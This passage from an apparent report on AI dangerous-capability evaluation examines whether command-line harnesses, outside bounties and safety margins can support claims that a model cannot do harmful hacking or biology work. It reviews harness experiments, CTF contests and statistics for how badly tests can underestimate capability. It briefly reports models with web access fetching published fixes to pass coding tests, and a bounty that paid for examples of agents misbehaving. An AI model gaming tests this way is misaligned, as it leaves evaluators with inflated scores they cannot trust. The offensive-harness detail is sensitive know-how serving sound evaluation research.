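In mathematics, a set is closed under an operation if the operation never leads outside the set. The whole numbers are closed under addition because the sum of two whole numbers is another whole number. CodeAct, a method in which the model acts by writing code, rests on a similar idea about software. According to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), CodeAct's inventors argued that code can do everything that separate tool calls can.

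Let c stand for a command line with a compiler and internet access. The closure argument then has three steps:

1. Every software tool is a program that a model with c can write or install.
2. So the model can assemble any software toolset T in the attacker's reach R, starting from c.
3. So the model scores at least as well with c as with T: S(T) ≤ S(c).

The third step is the dominance premise, restricted to software. If it is true, a failed test with c supports an inability claim about every software toolset within reach, including those nobody has written yet.

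The first step is hard to fault as a statement about what is possible. The weak point is the move from the second step to the third, because a model may be able to build a tool and still not build it within its token budget. Let k(T) be the number of tokens the model needs to write or install T, and B the budget for the task itself. The argument then supports only this:

S(c, B + k(T)) ≥ S(T, B)

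Even with a command line, the model can fill a gap in the list only if it works out which tool would help, tries to build it and gets it right. An evaluator could tell the model what to build, but only if the evaluator had already thought of the tool.

In the invented test of forty tasks, the model solved four with its twelve tools and nineteen with the student's add-on. Suppose the evaluator replaces the twelve tools with a command line, and the model still solves four tasks without the add-on but writes its own version of it in 30% of attempts. With one attempt per task, the expected score is 0.3 × 19 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.5, below the threshold of fifteen. With five attempts per task, the chance of building the add-on at least once is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, and the expected score rises to about 16.5. The evaluator would therefore detect the danger only with five attempts, although the model could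 build the add-on in both tests.

An attacker also has to write a tool only once. If the add-on takes 20 million tokens, the attacker can write it in one go and use it on every target. In a test that starts each task on a clean machine with a limit of 10 million tokens, the model never finishes writing it.

In the Incalmo experiment, the models that failed with a command line could in principle have written a toolkit like Incalmo, but none did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later succeeded on some of the networks without such a toolkit.

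### Minimal harnesses on coding tests

If closure held in practice, a harness with only a command line would do about as well as an elaborate one, and on coding tests it often does. The standard minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a command line. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected published scores on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to repair 500 real faults in public software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with OpenHands, a far richer harness with a file editor and a web browser, a difference of four tasks. Anthropic's own harness scored 80.9%, but the figures come from different sources with different reasoning settings, so the comparison is loose.

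In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment. They tested seven models in mini-SWE-agent and two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. The repeats matter because a model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness also altered 13%. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of easier tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points.

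Liu and Han also removed parts of Claude Code while it ran Claude Opus 5. On the hardest set, removing either the file-editing tools or the command line left the score within one task of the unmodified runs. A strong model can evidently work around any one missing tool. This supports the general idea of the closure argument but gives the command line no special place in it.

These results are limited evidence of dominance. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of the easier tasks with every harness, so a better harness could hardly have scored higher. Averages also hide differences between particular pairings of model and harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks with OpenCode in each of two runs, but only 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent, a gap of 14 points. Dominance has to hold for the model under test, so an evaluator of that model who relied on the command line alone would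 have missed those points. With Qwen3.8-27B, however, OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not let the model continue a response after hitting a length limit.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a similar pattern in pass rates but a very different one in token use. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. With the same model, tokens per solved task ranged from roughly 28,000 in a harness called Goose to 1.1 million in OpenCode, about a 40-fold difference. Vats and Golev limited each attempt to 15 minutes. Under a tight token budget, pass rates would probably have differed more, because the harness that used more tokens would have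 run out first.

All three harnesses were general-purpose, so the study cannot show what happens when one harness has a specialist tool that the others lack. Only six of the 50 tasks concerned security, and each harness succeeded in one or two of its twelve attempts at them.

Public leaderboards show larger gaps between harnesses. Guo and colleagues looked at 20 models that had results with at least three harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points, and for 14 of the 20 models it was 10 points or more. GPT-5 scored 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex. Entrants choose their own prompts and tune their harnesses to the benchmark, so the gaps partly reflect effort. But an attacker would also tune a harness to the target, so the tuned score is the relevant one for an inability claim. Some of the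 gap may come from speed, since Buchanan and colleagues found that most of Codex's lead on a related test disappeared when the models had far more time.

More tools can also make a model perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested each of four models on chains of coding requests within the same project, using mini-SWE-agent and three richer harnesses. No richer harness completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a light open model, completed 29 percentage points fewer with Codex than with mini-SWE-agent. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, found that the ranking of four harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. An evaluator should therefore test the bare command line even when a richer harness is available, but should not expect the command line to do best every time.

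### A model that writes its own tools

The coding comparisons mostly show that models can do without extra tools. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the closure argument more directly by having models make the tools they lacked. Its harness starts as mini-SWE-agent, with instructions in the opening prompt for writing a tool as a script and running it. After every step, the model gets a short reminder to consider whether a new tool would help.

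The tools were mostly small. One model wrote a file editor that warned it when a replacement had failed, which the usual command does not do. Another script displayed library catalogue records in readable form to help fix a bug in software that processed them. The table gives the share of tasks solved with the plain command line and with tool-writing, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and on a random 50 of them.

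| Model | 500 tasks, plain | 500 tasks, own tools | 50 tasks, plain | 50 tasks, own tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | not run | not run | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 60% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | 62% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | not run | not run |

On the full benchmark, all four models gained between three and five points. Each gain could be luck, since Liu and Han cite repeated runs of one unchanged setup that varied by up to six points. It is less likely that all four rose by luck, since the chance of that is one in sixteen if tool-writing made no difference. Results on 50 tasks are noisier, as the two rows for GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 show.

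The reminder after each step accounted for much of the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% of the 50 tasks without tool-writing, 64% when only the opening prompt mentioned it, and 76% with the reminders as well. The model had the same abilities and command line in all three conditions. An evaluator who supplied only the command line would have measured 62%. Under the closure argument, these setups are equivalent because the model could have written the same scripts in each.

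The method cut GPT-5 Nano's score from 22 tasks to seven, a 68% drop. Xia and colleagues read its transcripts and found that it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. Inability claims are most plausible for weak models, which are also the least able to fill gaps in their own toolsets. But an attacker can fill those gaps by giving a weak model a harness that a stronger model has evolved. Some of those harnesses roughly doubled a small model's score.

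*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave four models either a command line alone or a command line with ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files, and kept the rest of the harness fixed. The ready-made tools helped models that were poor at the command line. Models that were good at it worked well with the command line alone, at a much lower cost. The tools also came with automatic checks after each edit, which may account for part of the gain. The light model in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* did worse with richer tool sets, which suggests that a weak model needs the right tools and does worse with the wrong ones. Evaluators of a weak model therefore have to search harder for a good toolset and can rely less on the model to find one.

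The command line also cannot give a model an ability it lacks altogether, which may be why rewriting the harness did not help Zhou's model at NetHack. A model that fails for this reason would also fail with most other toolsets, so its failure is good evidence for the inability claim. But this case is hard to tell apart from that of GPT-5 Nano, which did better before anyone asked it to write tools.

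### Whether the coding results carry over to hacking

Repairing software suits the closure argument unusually well, because the model needs to read, search and edit text files and run tests, and a command line can do all of that. Attacks on software, however, often start from a compiled program with no source code, so the model needs a decompiler. It could install Ghidra in a few minutes, but writing a decompiler from scratch would take far more than a normal token budget. Xia and colleagues note that finding flaws in commercial programs requires decompilers and other analysis tools.

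In security, the argument depends mostly on the model being able to install tools, which requires the internet. Coding evaluators have good reason to cut the connection. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the published repair from GitHub in 71% of their attempts, and the researchers had to discard those runs. They then ran everything offline. This broke OpenCode's search function, which downloads a program on first use, so they had to install that program beforehand.

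An evaluator can compromise by blocking known solutions, as Wallace and colleagues did for their hacking tests, or by giving the model a local copy of public software archives. The local copy is itself a tool list, though a very long one, and it lacks anything released after the evaluator made it.

Direct evidence from security is mixed. When Turtayev and colleagues removed the extra software packages from their agent, it solved three fewer of the 85 tasks, which suggests that a bare system is nearly enough for high-school exercises. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used much harder material, testing models on 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It graded how far each model got, from triggering the flaw to taking full control. Every model had the source code, the official fix, a command line and the usual debugging software, and could take up to 300 turns.

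With this basic setup, GPT-5.5 took full control in none of the 41 cases. With Codex it did so in one, at about a fifth of the cost per attempt. Lee and Brumley call the improvement real but small, and it is small compared with the difference between models, since Anthropic's Mythos Preview took full control in 18 cases with the basic setup. But for an inability claim, going from zero to one can matter more than its size suggests. A report based on the basic setup could have said that GPT-5.5 failed to take full control of any target, and the Codex result would have contradicted it. Luck may explain part of the change, since the model had already come within one step of full control of the same target without Codex.

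In a second experiment in the same study, Lee and Brumley sent the models coaching messages during the attempt, similar to the reminders used by Xia and colleagues. With coaching, GPT-5.5 reached an intermediate stage on 22 flaws, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached one on eight, down from 16, partly because more of its runs stopped early. An evaluator who wants to know what a model will do with a command line has to try several ways of prompting it, including without coaching.

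AISI, one of the most experienced evaluators, says its estimates of how long a security task models can complete are too low, partly because it used a simple harness and a low token limit. It therefore does not treat a simple harness as a substitute for every better one.

### What code cannot supply

The closure argument covers only software that a model can write or download. Dangerous work in biology and chemistry also depends on other things, and a command-line test gives no direct evidence about them.

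Trained scientific models are a borderline case. A language model might be able to write the program for a protein-structure predictor, but it cannot write the large file of numbers the program needs, which comes from training on a great many structures that laboratories measured over decades. Neither a data analyst nor a language model could repeat that training on a $1,000 budget. The model can download and use the file if it is public, the test allows downloads, and the computer is powerful enough. A command line does not help if the file is private. In its virus-evolution test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI supplied several specialist models ready to use, so the model did not have to obtain them itself.

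An attacker can buy licensed data and commercial software, but a model in a sealed test cannot. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the attacker in the risk model could afford, then buy and install it. The list has to include these purchases as well as the command line, which covers everything that code can provide. This is still an improvement on a list of specialist tools, because it replaces thousands of small tools that change every week with a few expensive items that change slowly.

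Laboratory equipment and the skill to use it are what code is least able to provide. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on how much they limit software. In the summer of 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Participants attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a DNA copy of its genes. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

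The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI help reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

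If handling cells and liquids is what stops a novice, a new program for analysing sequences will probably not remove the obstacle. That gives an evaluator a reason, independent of any list of tools, to expect a small g. But that reason rests on a trial in which only nine people completed the core sequence, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and a later model might coach a novice through the physical steps much better, perhaps by looking at photographs of the experiment.

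The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already have the manual skills and may be held back by the analysis and design work that software does well. It does not cover attackers who pay a commercial laboratory to run their experiments. With an account and a payment card, a model at a command line could place such an order itself. Its success would then depend less on its tools than on the laboratory's customer checks.

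## Paying outsiders to beat the evaluator's score

An evaluator's own staff can try only the tools and prompts that occur to them. An elicitation bounty brings in other people's ideas. It lets them use any tools they like and offers a prize to anyone who gets a higher score out of a model than the evaluator did. METR (2024) warned that ordinary users may do something similar by trying many different approaches once a company releases a model.

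A winning entry disproves the dominance premise, which holds that no toolset within reach beats the evaluator's list, but it does not necessarily refute the inability claim. In the invented test, the official score was four tasks out of forty and the threshold was fifteen. An entry that solved seven would show that the gain from better tools, g, is at least three without refuting the claim, while one that solved nineteen would refute it. An unclaimed prize is harder to interpret, because perhaps nobody tried very hard.

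### Palisade's two competitions

In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov tested the idea in two contests with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training. The AI vs. Humans contest gave AI agents and human teams the same 20 challenges, 48 hours and a $7,500 prize pool. All the challenges were in cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program operates), so an agent could solve them on its own computer. Palisade had set the difficulty so that the agent from its InterCode-CTF study would solve about half of them.

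A week later, Palisade added an AI track to Cyber Apocalypse, a public event with 62 challenges of many kinds and 8,129 registered human teams. The table shows how many challenges each agent solved. A dash means the agent did not enter.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade, Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | – |
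| Cyagent | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | – |
| Palisade, InterCode-CTF agent | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade, Aider | – | 3 |

In AI vs. Humans, more effort did not lead to more solves. Alias Robotics, the company behind CAI, had spent about 500 hours developing its harness. The entrant Imperturbable spent 17 hours, mostly adjusting the prompts for two existing harnesses. Palisade used off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for CTF challenges. All three solved 19 of the 20 challenges, though a better agent could have solved only one more.

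Petrov and Volkov credit the high scores to crowdsourcing, but an evaluator who had tried Claude Code as a second harness would have reached 19 without offering a prize. The teams also brought their own agents, and Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) mentions both OpenAI's o1 and Claude, so some of the differences in score may come from the models. A true elicitation bounty would fix the model and let only the elicitation vary.

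Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for using outsiders. Only one outside team entered, Alias Robotics, and its agent solved 32% of the challenges, compared with 8% for Palisade's best. A report based only on Palisade's entries would have put the share agents could solve at 8%. Petrov and Volkov explain that their harness could not handle remote machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. But Claude Code solved at most five of the roughly 21 others, so this flaw probably does not explain the whole gap.

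Even 32% was not the limit. In *Cybersecurity AI*, the company's own account, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) say they ran CAI for only three hours of a contest that lasted several days. CAI ranked 22nd when they switched it off and 859th by the end. A contest score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many hours and tokens the system used.

Recruitment was the weak point of the experiment. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI for offensive security, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov suspect that these companies serve private customers or already prove their skill on bug-bounty platforms, where software companies pay people who report security flaws. One of three invited research groups and one of two invited AI companies took part. Alias Robotics and a few individuals volunteered without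 an invitation.

### Contests since then

Palisade's next bounty, in August and September 2025, paid for examples of AI agents misbehaving rather than for high scores. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards. To measure hacking ability, Palisade entered a model in other people's contests. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) used only ChatGPT or Codex and still placed 25th of 368 active teams at ASIS CTF, one of the year's hardest events. The organisers had written the challenges for the event, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers. Bounty sponsors could also take fresh tasks from CTFs, since organisers hold hundreds every year.

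Far more outside teams competed in NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest held in November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one of its 36 challenges, and together they solved all but three. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that one human team solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32. That is only one fewer than all the AI teams combined. A sponsor could have invited only the best AI team and lost little, but nobody can reliably pick that team in advance.

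Teams near the top often used ordinary tools. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that came fifth with 38 of 45 flags; the winner, CAI, got 41. The agent's developer launched Claude Code or Codex and encouraged it to try something new whenever it gave up. People supervised the AI teams, so these scores include some human judgement. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents alongside human players. If an expert working with a model beats the official score, the sponsor still has to find out whether a data analyst could have done it with the same tools.

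CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025) may be the closest contest to a bounty on an official score. It gave every entrant the same baseline agent and 50 challenges and asked for improvements. However, its files included the correct flags, and only a rule barred entrants from using them. A sponsor with money at stake would have to keep the answers secret.

### What an unclaimed prize proves

Suppose a sponsor offers a prize for reaching the threshold, and n teams try and fail. Let p be the chance that one more team of the same sort would succeed. If the teams are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so many failures would have had only a 5% chance:

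p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Teams that failed | 95% upper bound on the next team's chance |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The seven agents in Palisade's first contest would therefore provide weak evidence if they all failed. Thirty failures would be better, but they would still be consistent with a 10% chance of success per team, which is high if many attackers try. Let p be the chance that a single team or attacker succeeds, and n the number of failed teams. To be 95% confident that the chance of even one success among N attackers is at most 5%, the sponsor needs both (1 − p)^N = 0.95 and (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Dividing the logarithms gives n/N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58. The sponsor would need about 58 failed teams for every attacker, or about 5,800 for a hundred attackers.

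Real teams are not independent, because they copy one another and use the same products. If thirty teams use only three different harnesses, and teams with the same harness succeed or fail together, the sponsor has only three independent results, and the bound rises from 10% to 63%. In AI vs. Humans, the four best agents all missed the same challenge. If each had missed one at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 8,000. The challenge was solvable, since 19 human teams solved everything. Hack The Box guesses that the agents needed to inspect a running program or unscramble heavily disguised code. If so, the agents may have lacked the same tool, in which case more entrants like them would not have helped.

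Some failures also represent very little work. Applied to NeuroGrid's 120 defeated teams, the formula would give a bound of about 2.5% for each of the three unsolved challenges. But a team counted as active if it attempted any challenge, so some may never have tried those three. Schneier (1998) raised the same objection in *Crypto-Gram* to contests that dared the public to break a cipher or a firewall, asking whether ten people who each work 100 hours add up to 1,000 hours of analysis or whether they all tried the same things.

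He also described a contest from the mid-1980s in which the designers of the FEAL cipher published an encrypted message and offered a prize to the first person to read it. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke the cipher repeatedly by other methods, including some that the contest's rules had ruled out. An elicitation bounty could fail in the same way if it capped the token budget or banned fine-tuning when real attackers face no such limits.

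The formula also wrongly assumes that contestants and attackers come from the same population. For a claim about data analysts with $1,000, this makes the bound cautious, because most people who enter hacking contests are much better at hacking than those analysts. For a claim about criminal gangs or states, the bound may be far too low, because these attackers have more time and money and choose targets that suit their methods. All nine start-ups refused, which suggests that the most capable civilian teams may stay away too.

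### Estimating how many tools remain unseen

A contest can also reveal how complete a tool list is, provided the sponsor records which tools each successful entry used. Some tools will appear in many solves and others in only one. The Good–Turing estimate, which the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised, uses the tools that appear once to estimate how often new ones will turn up:

chance that the next solve uses an unseen tool ≈ N1 / N

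N is the number of solves, and N1 is the number that relied on a tool found in no other solve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contest produces 200 solves and 12 of them relied on such a tool. The chance that the next solve uses a tool found in none of those 200 is then about N1/N = 12/200, or 6%.

In 12 of the 200 solves, the tool used appears in none of the other 199. If any one of those 12 had come last, it would have introduced a new tool. Nothing makes the 201st solve very different from the first 200, so its chance of introducing a new tool is about 12 in 200, or 6%.

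An evaluator who put every tool from the contest on the list would therefore still expect about 6% of future solves to use a tool that isn't on it. The chance that at least one of the next fifty solves does so is 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95%. If only one solve in 200 had used a one-off tool, that chance would be about 22%.

The estimate measures how often new tools appear, but not how much they raise the score. A new tool might be one more text editor. The estimate also depends on what the sponsor counts as a separate tool. N1 will be large if every private script counts separately, but it may be zero if all scripts count as "Python". If one team writes a tool and uses it for nine solves, the tool is counted nine times and looks common, although no other team had it. Counting each tool once per team would correct this.

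A Good–Turing estimate is hard to apply to inability claims because it is based on successes, and a model that cannot do a task produces few or none. The sponsor can count the tools that succeed on easier tasks of the same kind, but the hard tasks may need different ones. The estimate also covers only tools that contestants could have used at the time, so it cannot predict what people will build later.

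### Checking a winner

Some entrants will beat the official score by luck. In the invented test, suppose no harness is better than the evaluator's and the model has a 10% chance at each of the forty tasks. The average score is four, but with thirty entrants there is about a 72% chance that at least one will score eight or more. An entrant can also tune a harness to the practice tasks until it works only on those tasks. Before paying, the sponsor should therefore rerun the winning harness on new tasks with the same token budget as in the evaluator's test.

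Bug bounties generally pay only for the first report of a flaw, according to a list of design choices reproduced in the review *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025). That makes sense for a company that wants to fix the flaw, but an evaluator also needs to know how many teams found the same tool and how many failed. Paying a small amount for each complete log, whether or not the attempt worked, would give the evaluator the numbers that both statistical methods need. 0ca has already published the records of all its attempts at NeuroGrid.

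### Access, secrecy and money

Entrants need a version of the model that does not refuse, but removing refusals helps malicious entrants as much as honest ones. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed a compromise in a 2023 report. About twenty vetted people would sign confidentiality agreements and spend a week with a company's private systems, competing for prizes of up to $100,000. Some could also get permission to fine-tune the model. Rethink Priorities estimated the cost at $260,000 plus four months of staff time.

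Giving twenty vetted people a version of the model without refusals solves the problem of refusals but leaves out much of the crowd. If all twenty failed independently, the 95% upper bound on the next person's chance of success would be 14%. Vetting would also exclude people who cannot sign an access agreement or take a week off work, though they may have the unusual approaches the evaluator lacks. A sponsor could instead run an open contest on harmless tasks, then try the best harnesses on the version without refusals. Entrants would never need access to the dangerous model, but they also could not adapt their tools to it.

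Publishing a winning method has a similar drawback, because a harness that gets more out of a model is also useful to attackers. Two people interviewed by Rethink Priorities disagreed about this risk. Hjalmar Wijk, then at the evaluation group ARC Evals, worried that contestants would share techniques that others could use to cause harm. Alex Rice of HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform, argued that well-resourced attackers would find the methods anyway and that a bounty raises the chance that well-meaning people find them first.

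Rice's argument is more convincing for ordinary software, where the company can repair the flaw before anyone publishes it. A company cannot repair a model's ability to use a better harness. It can only restrict the model, and it can't do that if the weights are public. The sponsor can instead publish the score, the number of failures and the general type of tool, and give the harness only to evaluators. Outsiders would then have to trust the sponsor, which is a good reason for someone other than the model's developer to run the contest. A developer that wants to claim its model lacks an ability benefits if nobody wins the prize, so it has a reason to write narrow rules.

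The sums on offer have mostly been too small to pay for the work. Alias Robotics won $750 for 500 hours of work on the CAI harness, or $1.50 an hour, though it kept using the harness afterwards. In 1998, Schneier priced a competent cryptanalyst at $125 an hour and calculated that a $10,000 prize would cover two weeks of work, with no guarantee of winning. The bias contests that Kucenko and colleagues reviewed offered total prizes of only $7,000 to $24,000.

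Larger prizes have attracted stronger teams. A team from Samsung's research arm and three universities won the $4 million first prize in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and repair software flaws. Jamf's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* reports that the share of planted flaws that entrants found rose from 37% in the 2024 semi-final to 86% in the 2025 final. Better models probably account for some of that gain. NeuroGrid, which offered about $50,000, drew many more AI teams than Palisade had, but agents had also become easier to build by then. People on HackerOne say in surveys that they care more about learning new skills than about money.

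A sponsor can also base payment on hours worked. In late 2024, AISI invited outsiders to sell or license it new test tasks and harnesses that improve a model's performance. For a successful task, it offered £100 to £200 per hour of development. At that rate, the 500 hours behind CAI would have cost £50,000 to £100,000. AISI reviewed proposals before applicants built anything, which reduces the risk of unpaid work that Schneier thought kept good people away. But AISI still paid in full only if the finished work met its criteria, and a sponsor that reviews proposals has to choose whom to back. A mixed scheme would cover the costs of several promising teams and keep an open prize for everyone else.

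A criminal group won't reveal a harness for a prize worth less than the harness earns it. Schneier imagined offering $10,000 to anyone who could break into his home and steal a book. A burglar might get in, look around and decide to come back when there was something more valuable to take. The bounty can still work if an honest entrant can find the same way in. An honest entrant could plausibly rediscover a harness that connects public tools, like the one the state-sponsored group GTG-1002 built, but is much less likely to rediscover a method that depends on the attacker's private data. If several teams found the same method independently, that would suggest others can too.

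## Safety margins for tools nobody tested

A bounty finds a better tool only if somebody enters with one. An evaluator who uses a safety margin assumes that better tools exist, estimates how much they could add to the score, and passes the model only if it would stay under the threshold even with that addition. The margin turns the bounded-gain premise into a rule:

S(L) + g < θ

S(L) is the score with the tested list, θ is the threshold, and the margin g is the largest gain the evaluator expects from untested tools. In the invented test, the threshold was fifteen tasks out of forty, and the student's add-on raised the score by fifteen. A margin wide enough to cover that add-on would have failed every model, even one that solved nothing.

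### Where to put the margin

An evaluator who wants a margin of ten tasks can keep the threshold at fifteen and require a score below five, or can declare that the threshold is five. Both require the same score, but the second hides the margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds but don't say how conservative they should be. If somebody rounds down a threshold that came from experiments with apprentices, readers can't tell how much of the reduction allows for new tools and how much for doubts about the experiments, and nobody can check later whether the allowance for new tools was big enough.

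The evaluator can also add a margin in compute by giving the model several times the token budget that the attacker could afford and still requiring it to stay below the threshold. This covers attackers who are richer than expected, and tools whose main benefit is speed, as Codex's mostly was in the comparison by Buchanan and colleagues. It does much less against a tool such as a decompiler, which supplies a function the model lacks.

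Beth Barnes, co-founder of METR, described another kind of margin to Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. The evaluator makes the test easier than the real task by giving the model hints, splitting the task into steps or allowing an absurd amount of compute. The margin is the gap in difficulty between the easier version and the real task. For some tools, this removes the need to estimate g, as when the evaluator tells the model where a flaw is. Hints can also distinguish models with the same score. On simulated networks, gpt-oss scored zero without hints but had some success with them, so it was closer to a working attack than one would infer from the zero.

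### METR's measurements of 2024

METR (2024) set out the method in March 2024, in an example protocol for testing whether a model can do harmful work on its own. Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, already had a buffer for further training, and METR's protocol also covers better elicitation. The evaluator combines the test scores into a time horizon, which is roughly the task length (in human working time) at which the model's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones. The evaluator then raises the horizon to allow for later improvements and compares the result with the thresholds.

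How much an evaluator should raise a model's score to allow for untested tools depends on the decision. A company that plans to publish a model's weights has to allow for fine-tuning by strangers, and a company about to train a larger model has to allow for what the larger model could do. If the 95% confidence interval around the score included the threshold, METR's rule was to run the tasks again until it didn't, or to treat the model as above the threshold.

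METR did not think it could defend a full set of thresholds yet. It offered one "very conservative" figure, that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective training compute. The leading models probably now exceed one hour. AISI's estimates range from two to 14 hours, although they cover only security tasks and use a different measure.

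To find out how large the adjustment should be, METR measured how much post-training enhancements had raised the scores of agents based on GPT-4. It used 195 tasks that it judged moderately easy, from 12 families, with 500,000 tokens for each. In the simplest harness, with only a command line and Python, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release, which had OpenAI's post-training, on 30%. The gain was 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR's best agent gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

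METR then improved the harness around the June release. It added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and handling images. In the last version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a gain that chance could explain. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model much more capable after it has been competently trained to act as an agent.

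METR listed reasons why the estimates could be wrong in either direction. It had favoured tasks whose difficulty would show differences between these agents, which probably inflated the gains. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out several obvious techniques. The tasks were also a poor match for dangerous work. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weight, and only two of the 195 tasks concerned cybersecurity.

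The larger gap for a tool list is that no version of the harness had a specialist tool. The eight points measure what general tools and a better way of choosing actions added, so they don't show what a program like Incalmo would have done. Performance also levelled off before 500,000 tokens, whereas AISI later found that newer models make good use of tens of millions.

METR lists the study only as research that "could inform the 'safety margin'", and the study's GPT-4 figures are too old to use directly. An evaluator in late 2026 would have to rely on harness experiments from the past two years, most of which had other aims. Their results vary widely. Lin and colleagues found gains of less than six points for Claude Opus 4.6, Liu and colleagues found a 13-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CTF tasks, and Incalmo raised Claude Sonnet 4's result from 3 of 40 networks to 37.

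### From a past gain to a pass mark

Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, and the evaluator bases the margin on the rise from 40% to 92% that Petrov and Volkov quote for InterCode-CTF. Subtracting that 52-point gain from the threshold gives a pass mark of −2%, so no model could pass.

The evaluator might instead treat the gain as a ratio. The score rose by a factor of 92/40 = 2.3, and 50/2.3 gives a pass mark of about 22%. But the same ratio cannot hold for high starting scores, because a model that starts at 60% would end at 138%.

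Statisticians often avoid this problem by working with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A shift in log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so it never takes a score above 100% or below zero. In this case:

- Odds before: 0.40/0.60 = 0.67
- Odds after: 0.92/0.08 = 11.5
- Factor: 11.5/0.67 ≈ 17.25
- Odds at the 50% threshold: 1
- Odds at the pass mark: 1/17.25 ≈ 0.058, which is a success rate of about 5.5%

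The same data therefore give a pass mark of 22%, 5.5% or none at all. The table repeats the calculation for other past gains.

| Past gain | Pass mark, gain in points | Pass mark, gain as a ratio | Pass mark, gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 71% (Naptime, as usually quoted) | none | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| 30% to 92% (InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o in both tests) | none | 16% | 3.6% |
| 40% to 92% (InterCode-CTF, as usually quoted) | none | 22% | 5.5% |
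| 37.2% to 50.2% (Sonnet 4.6, evolving harness) | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 30% to 38% (METR, better harness) | 42% | 39% | 41% |

The choice of scale hardly matters for modest gains that start not far below the threshold, but it changes the pass mark by a factor of up to about 4.5 for the jumps that make people want a margin. The largest jumps don't fit the ratio or odds scales. Six models went from no completed attacks to several once they had Incalmo, and a rise from zero is infinite on both scales.

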